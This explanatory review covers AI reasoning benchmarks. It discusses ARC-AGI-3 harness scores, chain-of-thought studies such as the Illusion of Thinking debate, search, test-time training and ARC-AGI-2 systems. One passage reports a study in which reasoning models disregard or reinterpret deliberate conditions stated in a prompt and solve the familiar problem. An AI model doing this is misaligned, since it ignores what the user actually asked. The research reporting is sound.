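By September 2026, ARC Prize was testing models both ways. Its *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

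| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points. It also cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

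The most widely circulated figure was the 99.9% at high effort with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

Lost reasoning cannot fully explain that increase, because Astra scored far higher than Sol even though the Standard harness did not keep its private reasoning either. Preserving its reasoning raised Astra's score further, to 98.6%, while Sol had scored 38.3% on easier games with similar settings. The difference between the models could come from better general reasoning, better note-taking, or more practice on similar games during training.

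In the row for no reasoning effort, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model that does no extended reasoning should have very little reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping more of the game's history, unless the model still reasons to some extent at this setting. Like OpenAI's experiment, the Provider Adapter both preserves reasoning and keeps more history. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize would have to test one harness that keeps the full history but discards the reasoning, and another that keeps the reasoning but not the full history.

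It is also odd that Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

#### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

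By this measure, Astra learned the games from less experience than people did. But the measure favours a player who thinks for a long time before each move. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for each one they finished, however many moves they took, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened.

### How Astra represented the rules

When ARC Prize studied the recordings, it found that Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it had invented for each game. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic model of the game, by which it means a set of written symbols for the objects, their positions and the ways they interact. Some of the notes look like this:

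| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" | The level and the current rotation of a part |
| "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" | A plan with three steps in a fixed order |
| "rotate=(49,18)" | Where to click to rotate something |
| "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" | The time, and the player's position, load and direction |

Notes like these could have prevented the failure in cd82. A written plan such as "rotate, then dip" remains available on the next move even if the harness deletes the reasoning behind it. Such notes also take up far less room than a grid of 4,096 cells.

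ARC Prize reports that Astra expressed how the games worked as logical rules. However, the examples ARC Prize quotes mostly record the current situation, the controls or the next steps. None states a general rule, such as what happens whenever two particular objects touch. The examples are evidence that Astra kept careful track of the game, but weaker evidence of how it represented the rules.

They also do not show that the shorthand caused the high scores. ARC Prize noticed similar but less precise notes in other models, and it did not test Astra with the notes removed or rewritten in ordinary English. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, took the findings as vindication. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also says the key unanswered question is how robust this ability is.

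The clearest example of rules building up comes from a separate test in which Astra could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat, another for guards that patrol, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra added each new rule to those it already knew, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 had intended players to do. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model together with its tools, and that the human testers had no such tools.

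ARC Prize does not regard any of this as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games are small, their rules are fixed and involve no chance, and each has a definite way to win. An agent in an office or a laboratory can't count on these conditions.

### Smaller models and newer harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026 tests what people can achieve without a commercial model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first eligible entry to score 100%. ARC Prize scheduled the final results of the ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 tracks for the same day.

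An interim prize went to the best open-source entries up to 30 June. ARC Prize names the winners and describes their methods, but gives no scores:

- Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python code.
- Reki came second with a model that looks at pictures of the board, chooses up to four actions and updates a written memory about every ten steps.
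- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad came third with a similar system that could also generate several possible actions and choose between them. His best run had this extra machinery switched off.

The Duck deletes its oldest messages when it runs out of room, one of the practices OpenAI blamed for Sol's low score. This may do less harm here because the program also keeps the game state in Python variables. Tufa Labs reported that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better base models and the use of images.

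Work on harnesses for the large commercial models has also continued. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia, though that does not necessarily mean it scored 100%. *VISTA* gives Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a harness built around images and tests them on the 25 public games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) examines whether models can design harnesses themselves, and notes that the benchmark leaves memory, tools and planning to the harness. If a model can build a good harness after encountering a new game, it is harder to argue that the intelligence came from a human engineer.

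## Does more chain of thought help when there is more than one rule?

GPT-6 Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 let it use what it had worked out many moves earlier. A chain of thought lets a model do the same within a single answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If it answers immediately, it has to take every rule into account within that computation, but if it writes out steps first, it can read each one back while working on the next.

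A chain of thought should be especially useful when the right rule depends on a cue. In the invented puzzle about outlines, a model could write that the first shape moves left because it has a red outline, then that it turns yellow because it has two holes. Each step checks one condition and applies the matching rule. Hao and colleagues' card-sorting results fit this explanation, since their models did far better with a chain of thought than without one.

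Writing out steps also gives a model a chance to correct its mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with *instruct models*, which developers train to follow instructions but not to reason at length. When an answer contained no detectable mistake, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time. Their accuracy differed largely because of how often they recovered from mistakes. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as instruct models, though on one set of visual puzzles they still recovered only 23% of the time. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching, instruct models recovered more often and scored higher overall.

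### How a chain of thought can go wrong

When a model writes a wrong step in its chain of thought, the step stays in the text and the model builds on it. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates this well. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

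In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model run without its reasoning mode, attempted a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct. Then the model put disk 5 on a peg that already held disk 3. It made another 40 moves, all invalid, and reported that it had finished at move 63, which is the number of moves needed for six disks.

Longer chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake. As with long lists of rules, small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a chain of a hundred steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. That estimate is too pessimistic for a model that catches its own errors, and too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely.

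### Reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize has tested many models at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how much each increase in effort added to the ARC-AGI-2 score and to the cost.

| Model | Change in effort | Gain in points | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 | low to medium | 0.7 | $0.18 |
| o3, 2025 | low to medium | 1.0 | $1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | low to medium | 9.5 | $0.71 |
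| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | medium to high | 0.4 | $0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | high to maximum | 2.1 | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 2026 | low to maximum | 15.4 | — |

Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from medium to high effort cost more than ten times as much per extra point as raising it from low to medium. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum, a difference of two or three puzzles. According to ARC Prize, gains typically level off like this as reasoning time increases.

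In 2025, extra reasoning produced only tiny gains on tasks with more than one rule, although it helped the same models on other tasks. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), moving from low to medium reasoning effort raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 41% to 53% and o4-mini's from 21% to 42%. On ARC-AGI-2, the same change helped each model solve only about one more puzzle. Extra reasoning seems to help most with puzzles that a model can already almost solve.

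Longer chains of thought therefore probably don't explain most of the progress since then. At medium effort, o3 scored 2.9% for $2.52 per task, while Opus 4.8 scored 71.7% for $2.39. Token prices differ between models, so cost is only a rough guide to how much a model wrote, but the scores differ by almost 69 points.

#### The runs that did not finish

ARC Prize also tried o3 and o4-mini at high effort, but most attempts timed out or returned nothing. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 answered 15 of the 120 tasks and solved one (6% of those it answered), while o4-mini answered 11 and solved two (18%).

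o3's high-effort score on ARC-AGI-1 can't be fairly compared with its 53% at medium effort, because it returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks that finished first were easier, and weaker settings had tended to fail the ones that never finished. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the score to about 30%, which isn't a fair measure either. ARC Prize left both models' high-effort runs off its leaderboard.

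#### Does longer reasoning cause mistakes?

In these runs, o3's wrong answers tended to use more tokens than its right ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies with the same finding. It also describes an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer.

A hard puzzle makes a model write more and also makes it more likely to fail, so wrong answers would be longer even if every extra step helped. The first finding therefore does not show that models should write less. Testing whether length does harm requires changing the effort while keeping the tasks the same.

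*TuringSpace* (2026) tests whether more reasoning effort helps four models solve 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. It helped only some of them. In a comparison of ten models at medium effort, the stronger models wrote much more on hard tasks than on easy ones, while the weaker models wrote nearly the same amount on both. The stronger models did not write more overall.

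*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers questions about what people in a story believe, including what one person thinks another believes. Changing the reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler sets of questions, and long reasoning hurt performance only on complex ones. Haznitrama and colleagues found that long reasoning hurt performance on matrix puzzles when the model had to choose among eight written answers. The best amount of reasoning depends on both the model and the task, so a result from one kind of puzzle doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

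### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most public dispute about chain of thought began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Rules for every move | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move one top disk; never put a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks |
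| Checker Jumping | Slide forward into the gap or jump one opposing piece; never go back | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves for *n* pieces per side |
| River Crossing | Respect the boat's capacity; never send it empty; keep actors away from rival agents unless their own agent is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Move only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

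The prompt states all the rules, so the model doesn't have to discover them, but every move has to obey all of them. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote far less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both. The reasoning models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though they were well below their output limit.

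#### What the chains looked like

The published chains of thought help explain these results. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a two-disk puzzle that takes three moves, then went through the solution six more times.

When Claude attempted River Crossing with two actors and their two agents, it restated the rule about rival agents correctly but then misapplied it. It rejected three opening sequences that broke no rule, then accepted a solution in which the first actor waits on the far bank without an agent while the second actor arrives with theirs. That breaks the rule, but Claude declared the solution perfect. Since Claude already had the right rule, a longer chain of thought would have helped only if its checks had become more reliable.

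#### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, that the experiment counted practical limits as failures of reasoning. A full Tower of Hanoi solution quickly becomes very long as disks are added, and in someone else's replication a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long".

The token limit may well explain failures on the largest towers. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they can use.

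The records of individual runs don't fit the explanation that models stop early to save space. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came after only 40 to 50 moves. Stopping early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't fully explain the collapse either. If the first error typically appeared after about 45 moves, a constant rate would spoil roughly 40–50% of 31-move solutions. The five-disk puzzle takes 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its moves must therefore have become less reliable in larger puzzles or later in the sequence.

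Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether random word choices were causing long solutions to fail. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness, whereas with randomness it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

#### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection is that the original River Crossing test included puzzles no model could solve. This is correct, because puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people have no solution. The revised paper drops them, though it describes a shift in "puzzle dynamics" rather than calling them impossible. It points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, starting with puzzles that can be solved.

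*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings.

A boat for four makes the puzzle easy, so that result is weaker evidence against Apple's than it sounds. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so no crossing risks breaking the difficult rule. With a boat for three, this method fails because only one complete pair fits, and someone has to bring the boat back. Gemini did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and also used the most tokens on those.

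The number of moves is therefore a bad measure of difficulty here. Gemini could repeat a safe pattern almost 200 times, but it had trouble when the boat's capacity and the rule about agents left few legal moves. This supports ARC Prize's view that interacting rules are difficult for models, at least for one model from 2025.

#### Shorter steps and supplied methods

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether the length of the answer caused the Tower of Hanoi results. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position it had reached. It still started failing at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards, usually because they moved the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

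Short prompts remove the output limit, but they also take away the model's earlier reasoning, much as ARC Prize's official harness did in OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3. The model had to work out from the disks alone which part of the solution came next. The experiment rules out answer length as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out lost memory.

Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt. Models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which the team took as evidence that models could not reliably follow logical steps. This interpretation is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method prescribes every move. But the method for Checker Jumping tells the solver to try every possible move and go back after a dead end. Following it by hand is itself a long search, so failure on that puzzle is weak evidence about whether models can follow prescribed steps.

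*LEAD* (2026) has a better design for this purpose. Its prompts give the best strategy for both puzzles and ask the model to write out the position after every move. The researchers can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

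This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have recalled the program rather than worked it out. Writing a program also doesn't require the model to keep track of 32,767 moves, because the computer does that. Code is the better way to get the puzzle solved, but listing the moves is the better test of whether a chain of thought can apply the same rules many times without losing track of the position. In 2025, models often failed that test.

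### Small models with known training data

The Apple team couldn't see its models' training data, so it couldn't tell how familiar each puzzle was. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on the letter operations described earlier. Because the researchers knew the training data exactly, they could separately vary the operations and their combinations, the length of the text or of the reasoning, and the form of the prompt.

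The models did well on problems similar to their training data and much worse as the problems became less similar. They still wrote fluent steps, but the steps no longer led to the right answer. A little more training on the new kind of problem largely restored their accuracy, which suggests they had learned the patterns in the examples rather than a general way to combine operations.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. The most useful lesson is that a plausible chain of thought is not evidence that a model has applied the rule. Claude's River Crossing solution is an example from a much larger model. The size of the decline is much less likely to carry over. A small model trained on only a few operations on strings of letters has nothing else to draw on, whereas a frontier model has been trained on millions of procedures in text and code. Reinforcement learning also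 rewards frontier models for right answers, while the small models were trained to imitate worked examples.

The study can't show which tasks are far from a frontier model's training data either. Without knowing this, someone who believes that chain of thought is imitation can attribute every success to familiar data and every failure to unfamiliar data. Researchers can test the theory only when they know what the training data contained.

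### Familiar problems with changed conditions

A chain of thought can also lead a model to break a rule that the prompt states clearly. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tests this with competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer works. Reasoning models often solved the original problem instead. In their chains of thought, they reinterpreted the new condition until it fitted the familiar problem, treated it as a mistake in the question, or paid attention to only part of the instructions.

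It is often sensible to assume that an unusual condition in a prompt is a mistake. In the two-disk puzzle from Apple's paper, Claude treated the description of the goal as containing a typo and correctly assumed the usual goal. This assumption does harm only when the condition is deliberate, and a longer chain of thought then gives the model more opportunity to reason its way to disregarding the prompt.

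For 2026 models the evidence is mixed. The two reasoning models that Albright and colleagues tested could accept inverted football rules, and slipped back towards ordinary football only after seeing worked examples. The models that ARC Prize studied mistook new games for familiar ones, but nobody had told them the rules, so a familiar game was a reasonable first guess. Their mistake was keeping that guess after seeing evidence against it. Neither study repeats the 2025 test, which stated an unfamiliar condition in the prompt of an otherwise familiar mathematics problem.

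### Long chains and contradictions

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, separate the length of an argument from conflict between its statements. They gave 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, three kinds of problem made from meaningless names:

- **Long chains.** The model reads up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", each leading to the next. Told that the first item is true, it has to say whether the last one is.
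- **Distractors.** A chain of four rules is mixed with up to 128 irrelevant ones.
- **Contradictions.** The model reads a chain of five rules and a statement that denies something the chain implies, such as "C is false" when A leads to B and B leads to C. The model has to answer "Indeterminate" instead of "True" or "False".

Length caused little trouble, and irrelevant rules caused trouble only for some models. Contradictions were much harder. The contradiction column combines cases where the conflicting statement comes before and after the chain:

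| Model | Trained to reason | 128-step chain | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | yes | 70% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, instruct version | no | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning version | yes | 100% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | no | 100% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | yes | 100% | 72.5% |

All seven instruct models scored 100% on the longest chains, even though each answer was limited to 128 tokens. That is too few to write out 128 steps, so chain of thought at first seems unnecessary for following a long argument.

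The design allows a much simpler explanation, that the instruct models tend to answer "True" regardless of the rules. "True" is always the right answer for the long chains and the distractors, and never for the contradictions. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the first two and 0% on the contradictions, almost exactly as the instruct models did. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a preference for certain answers and that a better test would balance the correct answers.

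The instructions are also unclear, because the prompt offers "Indeterminate" as an option but doesn't say to choose it when statements conflict. "True" is a valid answer in classical logic, where contradictory premises imply every statement.

Still, the reasoning models detected a problem in many cases. The contradiction concerns an intermediate step, so a model has to derive that step before it can detect the conflict, and a written chain should help with this. The results for the two Llama models are consistent with this, but the reasoning version of Gemma 4 12B chose "Indeterminate" in only 3 of 40 cases, so the ability to write a long chain was not enough.

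The reasoning version of Llama did better on contradictions but worse on long chains, which could also be because it had merely become less inclined to answer "True". Testing chains with a missing link, where "True" is wrong although nothing conflicts, would help separate the two explanations.

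## What do search and test-time training add?

A solver can produce many candidate rules and keep those that reproduce the demonstrations, instead of relying on a single chain of thought. This takes a lot of compute when a puzzle combines several rules, because each extra step multiplies the number of candidates.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a solver has 50 basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "fill enclosed areas", and builds programs by stringing them together:

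| Form of program | Calculation | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 50 | 50 |
| Two in sequence | 50² | 2,500 |
| Three in sequence | 50³ | 125,000 |
| One two-step program if a cue is present, another if not, with 20 possible cues | 20 × 2,500 × 2,500 | 125,000,000 |

The last row is a contextual rule, like the one in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about stacking shapes by outline colour. Real operations also need settings such as a colour or a direction, so the true numbers are much larger.

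A search has far fewer programs to try when the solver can check each rule separately. In the invented puzzle about outlines, one rule decides where a shape goes and another decides its colour. If each rule takes two steps, a search that only compares whole grids has up to 6.25 million pairs of programs to try, while one that scores position and colour separately has at most 5,000 programs. Separate checking doesn't work when the rules interact. In the crop-rescale-and-fit puzzle, an object doesn't match its hole until the solver has rescaled it, so a correct early step may not look like progress.

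A learned model narrows the search by proposing the most likely programs first. If it cuts the 50 operations to five at each step, the number of three-step programs falls from 125,000 to 125. But it may leave out an operation the puzzle needs. If its five options include the right operation 90% of the time at each step, they include it at all three steps only 73% of the time. The model's proposals are presumably worst for unusual combinations, which ARC-AGI-2 is meant to test.

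### Brute-force program search

Most of the successful entries in the 2020 ARC competition searched by brute force through chains of hand-written grid operations. Together, all the entries solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but the best one solved only 20%, presumably because the teams had written different operations and so could solve different puzzles. A single system with everyone's operations might have come closer to 49%, but would also have had far more chains to try.

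Icecuber, the 2020 winner, did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. This doesn't show that brute force fails on combined rules, because Chollet and colleagues had removed the tasks that the 2020 entries solved. The arithmetic above is a better reason to expect that failure.

### Test-time training

Test-time training changes the model itself. It updates the weights on the examples of the puzzle being solved, typically like this:

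1. The system makes extra copies of the puzzle by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all its grids in the same way.
2. It hides the output of one demonstration and trains the network to predict it from the others.
3. It predicts the output for the test input, often from several of the copies, and keeps the answers that agree best.
4. It discards the new weights before the next puzzle.

The network can learn a rule this way without anyone listing the possible programs. But this training has the same weakness as a search that checks only the demonstrations. In the invented puzzle, "the largest shape goes left" predicts every hidden position correctly, so training rewards it as much as the rule about outlines.

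In 2024 the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose from about 34% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved the top score but couldn't win a prize because it didn't publish its code, and the ARChitects came next with 53.5%. Chollet and colleagues credit the rise to *test-time adaptation*, which covers test-time training and test-time search, and report that every top team used it.

On ARC-AGI-2, however, the ARChitects' 2024 system scored only 2.5%. NVARC built on that system and won the 2025 competition with 24.0%. Both systems used test-time training, so it can't by itself explain the rise. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, NVARC improved the test-time-trained model, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and added components based on a tiny network that repeatedly revises its own answer. In *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) also combine adaptation to each task with a compact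 encoding of the puzzles and built-in assumptions about the structure of grids.

### What was the o3 preview doing?

The preview of OpenAI's o3 that reached 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 used a great deal of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the number of attempts and the total tokens for 100 tasks, from which the other token figures follow:

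| Setting | Score | Attempts per task | Tokens per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.7% | 6 | 335,000 | 56,000 | $26 |
| High | 87.5% | 1,024 | 57 million | 56,000 | $4,560 |

These costs are far below the $200 and $20,000 that Chollet and colleagues give. OpenAI never released this version of o3, so every price for it is a proxy, and ARC Prize now uses the price of the later o3-pro. On this basis, the price of scoring about 88% had fallen roughly 230,000-fold by July 2026, rather than a millionfold.

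Attempts were equally long at both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Making about 170 times as many attempts raised the score by 12 points. ARC Prize doesn't say how OpenAI chose its final answers from the 1,024 attempts.

#### Chollet's conjecture

In the same article, Chollet suggested that o3 searches over possible chains of thought. Each chain would act as a program written in ordinary language, and a second model would judge which ones looked promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores many branching sequences of moves and concentrates on the best. He labelled the idea as speculation.

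One of his reasons was that a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to the model exploring a huge number of paths and backtracking. But 1,024 separate attempts of 56,000 tokens each already add up to the 57 million tokens used, so the total can be explained without a hidden search tree.

OpenAI's statements at the time also point to something simpler. *o3 oh my*, a collection of reactions from December 2024, quotes OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and o3 as the result of scaling up that training. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that o1's improvement with more computation doesn't require search. Running a model many times and grouping its answers by how much computation they used could produce a similar curve.

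OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more detail, though about programming contests rather than ARC. An earlier system, o1-ioi, used test-time strategies designed by people and reached a rating of 2214 on the contest site CodeForces. Early versions of o3 reached 2724 without those strategies. o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of a faster one.

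That is a kind of search, but within the model's own chain of thought. So o3 may try out and reject possible solutions, as Chollet suggested, without the separate machinery he thought it needed. OpenAI hasn't described the ARC run in enough detail to settle the matter.

### Loops that run and revise

Chollet also pointed out a weakness of programs written in ordinary language. A computer can't run them, so another model has to judge whether they work, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar puzzles. A *refinement loop* can avoid this by using code:

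1. The model proposes a program.
2. The computer runs it on the demonstration inputs.
3. The loop compares the results with the correct outputs.
4. The model sees the differences and revises the program.

This should help with combined rules because the model gets more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. If every shape in the invented puzzle has the right colour but the wrong position, the model can keep the colour rule and work on the position rule.

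The loop still can't detect a wrong rule that fits every demonstration. Revision can also keep a model working from a bad first idea when a fresh attempt might have found a better one.

Refinement loops briefly led the ARC-AGI-2 rankings. Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.0% at $30.57 per task, but GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without an outside loop at $1.90 per task. These figures don't measure how much the loop added, because they don't include a score for Gemini 3 Pro alone at the same settings.

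### Land's system step by step

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes many independent attempts and then has a language model compare them. It mostly avoids revising the attempts. Land, an independent researcher, submitted the system to ARC Prize in December 2025. Its score of 72.9% was the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026.

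For each puzzle, the system works as follows:

1. It collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from prompts with the grids as text, ten from pictures of the grids, and eleven from prompts that ask for a program.
2. If the first eight candidates agree strongly, it skips the rest to save money.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads every candidate's reasoning and answer in one long prompt, then names a first and a second choice.
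4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the system's two attempts.

Land wanted variety because the most popular answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. In one puzzle, dfadab01, twelve candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another wrong answer, and one was right. The judges found that the candidates had the same main rule, which stamps a pattern onto the grid, but differed in what happens at the edge. They used one of the two attempts for each possibility, and one was correct.

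#### How much did the judges add?

Land ran the system once on the public set, which has 167 test grids across 120 puzzles. The figures he gives for that run allow a comparison of different ways to choose from the same candidates:

| Method of choosing | Test grids solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 | 71.9% |
| Judges pick from the candidates | 127 | 76.0% |
| Judges may also write a new answer | 128 | 76.6% |
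| A perfect choice from the candidates | 144 | 86.2% |

The judges added eight correct test grids, and a perfect judge would have added another 16. But taking the most common answers would have scored about 72% without any judges, while GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% on the semi-private puzzles. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is inexact, but most of the improvement probably came from making many varied attempts rather than from the judging.

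The judges wrote new answers 17 times but solved only one grid this way. That grid, from task 21897d95, is particularly relevant to combined rules because the solver has to divide it into rooms, read T-shaped arrows as instructions, and recolour the rooms that they point to. None of the 29 candidates got all of this right. According to Land, the judge took the correct parts from several of them.

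#### Which puzzles defeated it?

The system failed on 39 test grids. For 17 of them, at least one candidate was right but the judges didn't choose it. One of the 17 was the second test grid of e3721c99, the colour-key puzzle in which earlier models had not treated the rectangles as symbols. This system found the rule but didn't recognise it as the right one.

The judges often failed when the test grid contained something new. In one puzzle, water flows downwards in every demonstration, but a second test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges favored those candidates.

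No candidate was right on the other 22 grids. Land thinks many of these need long chains of dependent steps, and gives three examples. In one, the solver has to read a legend of movement directions, then simulate the movements within borders in several areas at once. But he didn't count how many of the solved puzzles need equally long chains, so this is only an impression.

More attempts can't help if every model makes the same assumption. The system stopped early on 37 grids and got 36 right. The one it got wrong, dbff022c, has a legend matching symbols to colours that the solver must read in reverse for the test grid, but every candidate applied it in the usual direction.

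#### The cost and the missing controls

The public run cost $2,390, or $19.69 per puzzle by Land's accounting, with 87% spent on generating candidates and 13% on judging them. The judging cost $309 and added eight solved grids, at about $39 each, compared with about $19 per solved grid for the whole run. Land calls the judging highly cost-effective, but to assess that we would need to know what another $309 worth of candidates could have achieved, which Land didn't test.

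The semi-private run cost $38.99 per puzzle. Land attributes the difference mainly to failed requests that the system had to repeat. The privacy settings for that run also prevented models from testing and correcting their code, which may have lowered the score.

Land tuned the system on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so its 72.9% score on unseen ones is more reliable. The system also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, at $11.40 per puzzle, though he hadn't used those puzzles to design it. This is good evidence that he hadn't just fitted the system to the public ARC-AGI-2 set, but the models inside it may have been trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

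The comparison of text, pictures and code is less conclusive. Of the 130 grids with a full set of candidates, two had answers found only through text, six only through pictures, and seven only through code. The groups contain different numbers of attempts and different mixes of models, so some of these differences may not be due to the format. Land treats the counts as a minimum for what each format contributes, but they could be too high, since the judges may not have picked the unique correct answer.

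He also reports that hints from an earlier step made the system worse by narrowing the range of ideas. But many of his code candidates came from writing a program, running it and revising it, so this finding doesn't count against refinement loops in general. He never compared independent attempts with revisions at equal cost.

### Neuro-symbolic systems

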